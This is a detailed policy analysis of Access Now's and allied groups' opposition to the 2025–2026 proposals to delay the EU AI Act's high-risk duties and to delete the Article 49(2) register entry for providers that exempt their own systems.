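# Access Now's opposition to delaying and weakening the EU AI Act, 2025–2026

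## What was to be delayed, and who wanted the delay?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start to apply in stages over the following three years. During 2025, companies, trade associations and several governments pressed the EU to postpone the later stages. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward a bill to do so. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, was one of the groups that opposed the delay.

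Access Now began in 2009 as a team of technologists who helped people in Iran get back online after the government blocked internet access around that year's election. It now has more than 130 staff on five continents. It runs a round-the-clock digital security helpline for activists and journalists, gives grants to smaller groups, organises the RightsCon conferences and lobbies lawmakers. One of its three registered offices is in Belgium, and it has a small team in Brussels. It also belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, as EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2016) records. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*, Hidvegi called coalition work essential because far more people work on the same laws for companies, governments and the EU institutions. Many of the texts in this dispute therefore carry Access Now's name next to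 dozens of others.

### The Act and its original timetable

The Act attaches different duties to different kinds of AI. A short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, has been illegal since 2 February 2025. Providers of general-purpose models, the large models that can do many different tasks and that power chatbots, have had duties since 2 August 2025. ("Provider" is the Act's word for whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses one.)

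Most of the dispute was about high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Article 6(2) covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 6(1) relies on the existing product laws listed in Annex I, which cover things like toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside check before sale. Providers of both kinds of system must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *AI Act changes*, counts these duties among the most onerous in the Act.

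The original Article 113, which the law firm William Fry quotes in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with some chapters starting earlier. The Annex III duties were to start on the general date, and the Annex I duties a year later, on 2 August 2027.

Nearly every argument for delay rested on the harmonised standards. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. For instance, data sets must meet quality criteria, but a developer still has to work out which tests to run and which records to keep. European standards bodies write harmonised standards to fill in that detail. Following them is voluntary, but the law presumes that a company that follows them complies, and the regulator has the burden of showing otherwise. Without standards, companies must still meet the requirements, and each has to work out for itself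 what they involve.

Some manufacturers also need the standards to avoid an outside assessment. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip that assessment if it has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. If the product contains high-risk AI, the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. A manufacturer without either would have to find an outside assessor, and EU countries were also late in designating assessors.

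### Simplification and the omnibus

The delay came out of a wider campaign to cut EU rules. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, delivered a report to the Commission that named accumulated regulation among the causes of Europe's weak competitiveness. The Commission followed in February 2025 with a plan titled *A simpler and faster Europe*. Its stated aim, as Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, was to lighten burdens on business while keeping high standards for EU values. In March the EU heads of government asked for cuts of at least 25% in the cost of administrative burdens, and at least 35% for small and medium-sized companies.

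The tool for this was the omnibus, a law that amends several existing laws at once. The first omnibus dealt with sustainability rules and introduced the device this dispute is named after, "stopping the clock". Lawmakers postponed the start dates of existing duties to give themselves time to rewrite those duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* counts the digital omnibus as the seventh package in the series. Its two main parts were the Data Omnibus, a bill to amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other data laws, and the AI Omnibus, a bill to amend the AI Act.

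The sustainability rules had been paused and then rewritten, so it was reasonable to ask whether anyone who wanted to pause the AI Act was after a pause or a rewrite.

### The calls for delay

Poland raised the idea with EU ministers while it chaired their meetings in the first half of 2025. The Polish presidency's paper of 2 June, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025), lists dozens of suggestions for simpler digital rules. One is to reuse the stop-the-clock mechanism where compliance tools such as standards are missing, with the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act as examples. The presidency presented this as a stakeholder proposal and offered it "for further analysis". The stakeholders at its April roundtable were thirteen industry associations and alliances, including BusinessEurope, DIGITALEUROPE and the American Chamber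 of Commerce to the EU. The paper names no civil society group at that event.

Poland's digital minister of state, Dariusz Standerski, promoted the idea in public session at the ministers' meeting on 6 June, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. His proposal was fairly narrow. In an interview with Bertuzzi (2025) a few days later, in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, he said that governments wanted conditional enforcement rather than a freeze, and that the condition should be the readiness of the compliance tools. He warned against a pause without conditions. He acknowledged that some people thought a conditional date would never arrive, and that others thought six more months would change nothing. Bertuzzi added that a postponement could let companies slow down their own work on the standards.

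Denmark took over the Council presidency in July and kept pushing for a pause. In October its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked in remarks to Agence Europe, "If they can't comply, what's the point?" She was referring to companies that had neither guidelines nor standards to work from (*Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

The best argument for delay concerns timing. By July 2025, reporters in Brussels understood that the standards would not be final until the summer of 2026, and the Annex III duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. A company that planned to rely on the standards would have had only weeks to apply them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, businesses consistently report needing at least twelve months to comply with even a single standard, and the high-risk rules would involve many. Even someone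 who supported the whole Act could worry about that. Access Now and its allies separately disputed who was to blame for the late standards. The timing argument supports delaying the high-risk duties until some time after the standards arrive, but it gives no reason to delay or change anything else in the Act.

The best-known appeal, an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues, asked for much more. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published it on 3 July 2025. The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the duties on general-purpose models, which were then thirty days away. They complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" made it harder to build European AI companies and harder for ordinary industry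 to adopt AI. They also objected that the Commission still had not published the code of practice it had promised, which was meant to show providers of general-purpose models how to comply.

Press reports differ on how many people signed. heise online, in *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*, counted 46 on publication, and the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *EU to address 'consent fatigue' and AI Act 'challenges'*, wrote of 50 business leaders that September. The letter on the initiative's own site has 58 names, probably because people went on signing after 3 July. Most signatories are heads or senior managers of companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, Siemens Energy and TotalEnergies. A few represent associations, such as the German AI Association and the European aerospace and defence industry body.

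None of the big American AI companies is on the list, which gave the letter much of its weight. Heise online observed that lobbying against the Act had until then come mainly from large US technology firms. This list included carmakers, banks and retailers that would have to use AI under the new rules. It also included Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two European companies that build their own large models and so had a direct interest in the general-purpose rules. American firms were making the same request at the same time. A Reuters report, carried by Citizen Digital as *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, named Alphabet and Meta among the companies that had urged a delay of years.

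The signatories said the pause was meant to allow both "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules", but did not say which mattered more to them.

On 16 September 2025, a year after his report, Draghi also called for a pause. His speech, as published in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (Draghi, 2025), was milder about the Act than the headlines suggested. He said the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and that the code of practice and guidelines had since clarified who was responsible for what. He therefore left the rules on general-purpose models alone, but said of the high-risk stage that "implementation of this stage should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks".

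That is an odd condition, because the drawbacks of a rule are hard to learn while nobody has to follow it. Draghi set no end date either. He said the GDPR had made data about 20% more expensive for EU firms than for American ones, but he gave no figure for the AI Act, which he called only a "source of uncertainty". He then said enforcement should rest on assessment after the fact, judging models by their demonstrated risks. Under the high-risk regime, most of the checking is done before a system reaches the market, so he was asking for a different kind of law as well as a delay.

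Meta (2025) made the most direct request, asking the EU to pause the Act "so that it may be reformed" in its submission of 14 October 2025 to the Commission's consultation on the digital omnibus. It wanted the EU to remove the rules on general-purpose models altogether, "recalibrate" the high-risk rules and reduce the number of national authorities, since some countries were designating more than ten. The general-purpose rules had by then already applied for ten weeks.

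Meta opposed those rules, arguing that the risks come from how people use a model and that lawmakers should regulate the use. It also objected, fairly, that lawmakers had added the general-purpose rules after the Commission had finished its impact assessment, so nobody had worked out what they would cost. Meta's other target was the threshold at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which is 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) of training. Meta said that developers cannot measure that figure exactly and that newer models such as DeepSeek's R1 reach high performance with far less computing. This objection is weaker because a provider can contest the presumption and the Act allows the Commission to adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

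Meta wrote that guidance could not fix these "structural problems". This matters for the delay because finished standards would not have helped Meta either.

The requests differed in what would have ended the pause. Standerski would have ended it when the standards arrived, and the signatories of the July letter after two years, whether or not the standards were ready. Draghi would have waited for better knowledge, and Meta for a new law. People used the phrase "stop the clock" for all of these requests, which made the coalition for delay look more united than it was.

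The trade association DIGITALEUROPE later openly linked the two aims. Its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), published while lawmakers were debating the Commission's bill, argued that fixing the timeline would let them "properly assess whether the AI Act works in practice". On this view, the delay would come first and changes to the rules would follow. By contrast, Niestadt reports that small and medium-sized companies in the Commission's consultation asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

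### How the Commission changed its position

In early June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, told ministers that they should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidance were late. A month later, the day after the companies' letter, the European Commission sounded much firmer. Its *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) records spokesman Thomas Regnier telling reporters that there was no stop-the-clock, no grace period and no pause. He said the dates were in the law and the Commission could do very little about them.

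This was only partly true. The Commission cannot change a date in a law alone, but it can propose that the Parliament and the governments change it. In the same answer, Regnier mentioned that a simplification omnibus was coming later in the year. When a reporter said the standards would not be ready until the following summer, he replied that they would be ready when they were ready.

The Commission's wording narrowed in September. On the 22nd, Yvo Volman, its director for data, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "overall moratorium" (Euronews, 2025). Asked whether that also excluded a partial pause, he did not say that it did, according to the IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*. The next day, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Virkkunen opposed a delay even as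 the Commission was weighing one for November or December. A week later Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said publicly that she did not support stopping the clock (CADE, *European competition chief says she does not support 'stop-the-clock' moves*). So the Commission was divided, or at least undecided, until quite late.

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November. The bill left the starting dates of the bans and the general-purpose rules unchanged, so Volman's statement remained literally true, but Regnier's did not. The Commission said its consultations had shown that standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities were all late, and that these delays together made compliance more expensive than expected. It had also been under heavy pressure from industry and the US government. The public record does not show how much each of these factors influenced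 the decision.

### How the proposed delay worked

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have replaced the fixed starting date for high-risk duties with one that depended on a Commission decision that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The Annex III duties would begin six months after that decision and the Annex I duties twelve months after it. If the decision came late or never came, the duties would begin anyway on a fixed date.

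| Part of the Act | Original start | Start under the November 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission's decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
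| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 |

The proposal would therefore delay the rules for Annex III by at most sixteen months and those for Annex I by at most twelve, well short of the two years in the companies' letter. It did not delay the general-purpose rules, which the companies had also wanted to pause. Its timing was closest to what Poland had asked for.

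The proposed trigger was looser than the Polish idea in one respect. The supporting measures "may include" harmonised standards, but also common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines, so the Commission could in principle have started the countdown before any standard was finished. The trigger would also have made planning hard, because a company with an Annex III system might have learned its starting date only six months ahead, half the time that businesses say they need for one standard. Industry groups saw this problem but disagreed about how to fix it. According to Niestadt, the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year after the standards were in place, while CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, wanted the two final dates and no trigger.

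The Commission expected the new timeline to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It expected to save them more, €222.75 million, through another clause in the same bill, which would end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they work with. The bill contained several more changes of this kind. Access Now objected to one of them, the removal of a public register entry, more strongly than to the delay itself.

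The Parliament and the governments had a little over eight months to adopt the bill. If they had not done so by 2 August 2026, the original Annex III date would have taken effect.

Moving the dates would have let more systems avoid the high-risk requirements, because the Act does not apply them to most systems already on the market when they begin. Under Article 111(2), such a system becomes subject to the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission proposed to clarify that selling one unit before the start date is enough for a provider to keep selling the same model without new obligations. For example, a hiring tool first sold to private employers in autumn 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day under the original timetable. Under the proposal,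 if the final date applied, it could have stayed exempt for as long as its design did not change significantly.

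## What did Access Now and its allies say against delay, and does the case hold?

Access Now fought the delay in 2025 mainly by signing three open letters with other groups and contributing to a submission that EDRi's office wrote. The arguments in these texts hold up well against rewriting the Act, but less well against a short delay with a fixed end. None of the three letters mentions the delay's most lasting effect, an exemption for products first sold during the extra months.

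### The four texts

EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) is dated 9 July, six days after the company heads asked for their two-year pause. Forty-three organisations and nine individuals signed the letter, which went to commissioners Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné and Valdis Dombrovskis. The signatories asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, to enforce it properly, and to propose changes only after a full impact assessment and a public consultation. Access Now signed the letter but did not draft it. According to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025), the drafters were ECNL (the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law), the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, the consumer organisation BEUC and EDRi.

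Access Now was also one of the 31 organisations that signed EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) of 23 September, which went to Virkkunen and the EU's heads of state and government. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and almost none had done so. The signatories wanted governments to pass the missing laws before the end of the year, and the Commission to make them do it.

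EDRi (2025) answered the Commission's consultation on the digital omnibus on 14 October, the same day as Meta. EDRi's office wrote the submission and thanked Access Now and five other member groups for their input. The submission does not attribute passages to particular groups, so readers cannot tell from it which arguments came from Access Now.

The last text, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, came out in November, shortly before the Commission published its proposal. Its 133 signatories included Access Now, trade unions, consumer groups and environmental organisations. They wanted the Commission to stop all attempts to reopen the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules and the AI Act. Delay was a small part of the letter, which gave more space to a public register of AI systems.

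### Was there any evidence that the rules needed changing?

The high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone, so EDRi argued that nobody could know how well they worked and that any change at this stage would rest on guesses. The EU's own lawmaking principles call for a factual assessment first.

This is a good answer to Meta, which wanted the high-risk rules "recalibrated" before any company had followed them. It's a much weaker answer to someone who only wanted to wait for the standards, because you can check whether the standards exist without first applying the law for a year.

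Small technology firms made that narrower case in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*. They said they were ready to comply in full, but the tools for doing so did not exist. They asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk duties until at least August 2027, and in any case until six months after the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (test environments that authorities supervise) were working. These firms were not among the companies that civil society was worried about, and their costs were real.

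In an interview study, *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) found that companies need at least twelve months to put the standards into practice. Kilian and Jäck had a stake in the question. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, which signed the companies' July letter, though he also runs an AI testing company that would presumably earn more from an early start. Jäck works at the policy institute of General Catalyst, the investment firm that led the letter. Still, the twelve-month figure matches what businesses had told lawyers elsewhere, and the joint texts of 2025 contain no objection to it.

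EDRi proposed better guidance instead of delay. Article 41 of the Act offers a stronger tool, because it lets the European Commission write "common specifications" that can stand in for missing standards. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that Karen Yeung, a law professor who signed the July letter, and her co-author Shaw recommend these specifications for politically contested digital products. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was "concerned by the delay" but had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance.

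The criticism that the Commission left common specifications unused is fair. But if companies need twelve months, the Commission would have had to finish the specifications by August 2025 to keep the August 2026 date, less than a month after the July letter. By then, common specifications could have shortened the delay but probably not prevented it.

### Did the Commission follow a fair procedure?

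The July signatories had asked for an impact assessment, and three months later EDRi complained of a "systematic lack" of impact assessments across the omnibus packages. The Commission had held "reality checks", meetings about how rules work in practice. EDRi said these were aimed at industry and left little room for civil society. The consultation closed only five weeks before the planned date of the proposal, and in its notice for that consultation the Commission had already stated that it did not expect the changes to harm fundamental rights.

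It is hard to defend that last statement. The Commission was asking the public for evidence and had announced part of the answer.

The Act provides for an Advisory Forum, which gives civil society and other outside groups a formal role in how the EU applies it. The July signatories also pointed out that the Commission had still not set up the Forum, a year after more than 30 organisations sent recommendations on how it should work.

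The Commission's best defence for skipping a full impact assessment is that time was short. The Annex III duties were due in August 2026, and an assessment could easily have used up the time that Parliament and governments needed to change the date. I would accept that for a bill that only moved dates. But this bill also made permanent changes, such as ending companies' duty to train their staff, and the August 2026 deadline didn't make those urgent. The Commission could have put them in a separate bill and assessed them properly.

 

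### Who made the standards late?

The July signatories wrote that industry was "mainly responsible" for the late standards, and the September signatories wrote much the same. If that is right, companies were asking for relief from a problem they had mainly caused.

The main evidence is *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog that also signed the July letter. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards. Its membership is confidential, so the researchers searched LinkedIn and similar sources for people who claimed to take part. Of the 143 they found, 78 (55%) worked for corporations or consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) for civil society.

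The European Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the sample is incomplete. It may also be skewed, since a consultant has more reason than a civil servant to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. The Commission later cited a questionnaire from the committee's inclusiveness group, which a trade union body leads. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ partly because an expert listed as independent in one could be listed as a consultant in the other.

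Headcounts are a poor measure of influence because national delegations cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. The EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment have no vote.

The watchdog also documents one case in which industry pressure slowed the standards down. Large technology companies wanted the committee to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. Other experts objected that it covers how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, and the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission also found the international standard unsuitable,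 which supports the experts' objection.

That is one of the ten subjects on which the Commission had requested standards. Some of the watchdog's interviewees suspected that companies were stalling on purpose, but the report contains no proof. The delay also had other causes. The Commission made its first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. When its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the structure and the scope. The committee also had no earlier harmonised standards on fundamental rights to build on. Industry probably bears part of the blame, but the evidence doesn't show that it was "mainly responsible".

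In October, EDRi made a better version of this argument, drawing on ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work. If late standards postpone the duties, companies that want the duties postponed have less reason to finish the standards. This is a problem whether or not anyone stalled in the past. The argument is strongest against an open-ended delay and much weaker against a delay to a fixed date, when the duties would apply even if the standards were unfinished. It also does little for a small firm that never had a seat on the standards committee and has to comply without the standards.

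### Firms that prepared and governments that waited

Both sides claimed to be defending legal certainty. CCIA Europe (2025), the technology trade association, wanted a pause until the missing standards were available, which it said would provide that certainty. EDRi replied that companies had been preparing for more than a year and that a pause would "punish" the ones that had started early.

They were mostly talking about different companies. If the date moves, a firm that was ready for August 2026 loses its head start and competes for a while with rivals that have spent nothing on compliance. Its preparation will still be useful when the same duties apply later, but may be wasted if lawmakers rewrite them. EDRi gave no figures for how many firms had prepared or what they had spent, so the size of the loss is unknown.

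Some support came from business. The September signatories cited *Let the Clock Run*, a statement by the TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies. The council's members sell assessments, so they had a commercial reason to want the duties to apply on time. However, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that another association in the same trade, for bodies that assess medical devices, had warned that there were too few organisations to review AI devices.

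The September letter also argued that talk of delay made governments hesitate, because they feared that their work on national laws would be wasted. The signatories called this a "vicious cycle", since the governments' lateness then became a reason for more delay. The full text of the letter is on the site of the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works.

The second half of the cycle is well supported, since the Commission went on to cite late authorities as a reason to postpone. The first half, that talk of delay made them late, is harder to show. Kroet (2025), in *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight*, reported in early May that governments were behind, a month before Poland took the idea of a pause to ministers. Talk of delay may have slowed them further, but it probably did not start the problem.

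The signatories also overstated one consequence. They wrote that without the national authorities that approve outside assessors, the whole system of conformity assessment "cannot operate". But for most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. The shortage of these authorities matters for products such as medical devices and for some biometric systems.

Three weeks later, the October submission described EU countries as "well underway" with the same task. Both statements can be true, since a government can be well underway and still have missed its deadline. But they would have given readers opposite impressions, and Access Now signed one text and contributed to the other. The September account does more damage to the case against delay, because companies cannot get answers from an authority that does not exist.

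### What happens to people in the meantime?

The high-risk rules are meant to protect people such as job applicants, borrowers and suspects, who have little say in whether someone uses AI on them. EDRi gave two examples of what could happen without these rules. Hungary had passed a law allowing real-time facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. In Austria, police had used facial recognition on recordings of protests without a specific legal basis, and a faulty match put one person in prison for two months in 2023.

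The Hungarian case shows weak enforcement, because it is about a ban that had applied since February 2025 and that the Commission did not propose to delay. The Austrian case better supports the argument against delay, because the Act's limits on searching recordings for faces are among the high-risk duties the Commission proposed to delay.

People keep some protection during a delay, because data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. EDRi itself described the Act's requirements as a way for companies to avoid breaking those laws. But people lose the advance checks. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool can still sue, but must first find out that the tool was biased, and nobody has yet had to test it or keep records.

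If every system had to comply once the new date arrived, this loss would last sixteen months for Annex III. It can last much longer because of the Article 111(2) exemption for systems already on the market. The adopted law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps that exemption and sets the Annex III date at 2 December 2027. Take one hiring tool, sold only to private employers, and change nothing except the month of its first sale:

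| First sale | Under the original date (2 August 2026) | Under the adopted date (2 December 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt unless its design changes significantly |
| January 2028 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |

Under the adopted date, the November tool can remain exempt from duties that the January tool has to meet. In 2031 an employer could still buy a new copy of the November tool, while a competitor sold one that had gone through the full assessment.

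The delay adds sixteen months' worth of new products to the exemption and gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027. How many products stay exempt depends on how often their designs change. Hiring software changes often, but the law firm Cobalt points out that the Regulation does not define which changes are big enough to end the exemption. A provider might put off an improvement to avoid losing it.

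The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, did raise this problem in a joint opinion on the Commission's bill in January 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that they warned that the effects of postponement and a wider exemption for older systems would add up. They also thought that making the starting date depend on a Commission decision could undermine legal certainty.

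The EDPB and EDPS did not oppose all delay, however. They accepted that some of the reasons for it were "at least partially objective", in the Romanian data protection authority's published wording. In their press release, they asked lawmakers to keep delays as short as possible and to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). This position is more persuasive than refusing to move any date, because a company may need a technical standard to know how much bias testing is enough, but it doesn't need one to tell people what its system does.

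## Why did Access Now think losing a public register entry was worse than delay?

Access Now's most distinctive argument was that losing a public register entry would be worse than delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules. Daniel Leufer, a senior policy analyst in its Brussels office, made this argument in *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission’s Omnibus* (2025) on 19 November 2025, the day the Commission published its bill. He wrote that public discussion of the Act was mostly about the delay and had largely missed the "most disastrous amendment", which the Commission had left out of its press release. This amendment would delete Article 49(2), which requires a provider to enter its system in a public EU database if it has decided that the high-risk rules don't apply to it. Leufer thought the delay was bad but "fundamentally only about delaying", since the high-risk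 duties would still take effect unchanged.

Unlike the delay, the deletion had no end date, and it would have let a provider exempt itself from the high-risk rules without anyone outside the company knowing. Leufer's contrast slightly overstates the difference, because products first sold during the delay can also stay exempt for years. The delay would also suspend the duties for every provider, while the deletion matters only where a provider claims an exemption it shouldn't have. Which does more harm depends on how many providers would wrongly claim the exemption.

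### How a system leaves the high-risk rules

A provider can work out whether Annex III makes its system high-risk by answering four questions. The rules are in *Article 6* of the European Commission's online copy of the law.

1. Is the product an AI system as the Act defines it? Software that only follows rules its programmers wrote is not.
2. Does Annex III list the intended use? If it doesn't, the system is not high-risk under this part of the Act.
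3. Does the system profile people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate them? If it does, it is always high-risk and the provider cannot claim the exemption.
4. Does the system meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3)? It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a human has already finished, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It may also look for patterns in past decisions, provided it doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.

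Meeting one condition is enough. Each condition is meant to identify systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they have no material influence on a decision. The provider itself decides whether its system meets a condition, and no authority has to approve that assessment before the product goes on sale.

Leufer called the conditions for exemption "very broad" and registration the "only safeguard" against abuse. He didn't mention the profiling rule, which denies the exemption to most of the hiring and credit tools people worry about, because scoring applicants counts as profiling. Nor did he mention that providers must document their assessment before sale and show it to national authorities on request. The Commission's bill kept both requirements. Article 80 of the Act also lets authorities re-examine an exempted system and fine a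 provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

But a provider decides for itself whether its tool profiles anyone, and an authority can't ask for the provider's documentation on a product it doesn't know about. Registration was the only safeguard that would have worked without someone already suspecting a problem.

Providers also had little help answering the fourth question. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, but *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out for consultation only in May.

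### How registration became part of the deal

The Commission's original 2021 draft had no such exemption, so any use listed in Annex III made a system high-risk. The Council and the Parliament each added one. The consultancy statworx describes an earlier version in which the provider had to inform the national authority, which then had three months to assess the risks. The provider could start using the system in the meantime, but a regulator would at least have known about every claimed exemption.

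On 7 September 2023, 118 organisations asked lawmakers to go back to the original draft (AlgorithmWatch, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, 2023). They objected that the companies the law was meant to regulate would decide whether it applied to them. According to Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, they expected legal uncertainty, different interpretations in different countries, and authorities without enough staff to check companies' self-assessments. They also thought unscrupulous developers would gain an advantage over responsible ones. Leufer's account of Access Now's warnings repeats these four points almost word for word.

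Later that month the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a compromise in *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). Annex III systems were high-risk by default, but a provider could decide its system was not high-risk based on three criteria (the final Act has four). It would then have to document its reasoning and register the system. Authorities could carry out random checks and order a provider to correct a misclassified system. The presidency said the documentation and registration were for "traceability and oversight".

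Parliament's own lawyers criticised the exemption. Leufer called their paper a "highly critical opinion", but when a member of the public asked for it, Parliament replied that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal paper dated 13 October (Schmalenberger, *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, 2023). The leading MEPs kept the exemption anyway, as Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reports. Negotiators agreed on the wording of Article 6 before the end of the month, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

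Leufer wrote that the exemption survived only because negotiators added registration. The presidency's note supports the weaker claim that registration was one of several conditions in the compromise. Even so, the Commission was proposing to keep the exemption companies had wanted and remove one of the conditions attached to it.

### A tool that only reformats CVs

A recruitment program might use a language model to put CVs with different layouts into one standard form, without scoring, ranking or rejecting anyone. It would be high-risk by default because Annex III covers recruitment, but its provider could claim that it performs only a narrow procedural task. That claim would probably be correct, since the Commission's draft guidelines give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task, according to the law firm Freshfields.

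Under the 2024 Act, the provider would still have to fill in a short form giving its name and contact details, the product's name, purpose and status, the condition the provider relies on, a short summary of its reasons, and the countries where it has sold the product (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex VIII*). The law adopted in 2026 keeps the form but drops the summary and the countries, as the European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the database must be public and should be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so that anyone can count the entries as well as read them.

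| Who is looking | Under the 2024 Act | Under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A job applicant or journalist | The public entry, including the condition claimed and the reasons | Only what the provider chooses to publish |
| A regulator | The public entry without having to ask, and the full assessment on request | The full assessment on request, if the regulator knows whom to ask |
| A competitor | The public entry, which it can compare with its own product | Only what the provider chooses to publish |

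Now suppose the provider adds a field in which the model estimates each applicant's "relevant experience", and recruiters start sorting by it. The tool would then influence who gets an interview, and it would probably profile people too. If the provider advertises better shortlists while its register entry still describes a formatting tool, a competitor or a journalist could notice the mismatch and complain. The draft guidelines require a provider to describe a product's purpose consistently, and a narrow description or a disclaimer doesn't exempt the product from the high-risk rules, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains. The register would give outsiders one of the descriptions they need to check for consistency.

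The register doesn't list the private employers that use an exempted tool, so a rejected applicant would still have to find out which product the employer had used. For policing, migration and border control, the European Commission's *Article 49* puts the entries in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, the provider doesn't have to enter the condition it relies on or its reasons. Leufer was particularly worried about security and migration, but in those areas the deletion would have taken information away only from regulators.

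A provider can also avoid the register by answering no to the second question. If it sells the CV tool as general document software and says it isn't meant for recruitment, it isn't claiming an exemption, so it has nothing to register. The authorities might disagree, but the database wouldn't help them find the tool.

### The open letter and the €100

Access Now made the argument in an open letter, *A call to EU legislators*, addressed to MEPs, national governments and two commissioners. The letter has 60 signatories, 52 organisations and eight individuals. They include consumer groups, trade unions, disability organisations and one public authority, Norway's equality and anti-discrimination ombud. Access Now's *AI Omnibus* page dates the letter to 10 February 2026, three days before the Parliament's deadline for amendments.

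EDRi, which also signed the letter, wanted lawmakers to reject the whole bill or, failing that, the delay and several other changes, according to its *AI Omnibus* (2026). The letter asked them to reject only the three paragraphs that removed the registration duty, so a lawmaker who supported the delay could still agree to that request.

The signatories predicted three consequences:

- Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, would not know how many companies had exempted themselves. If one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six, nobody would notice.
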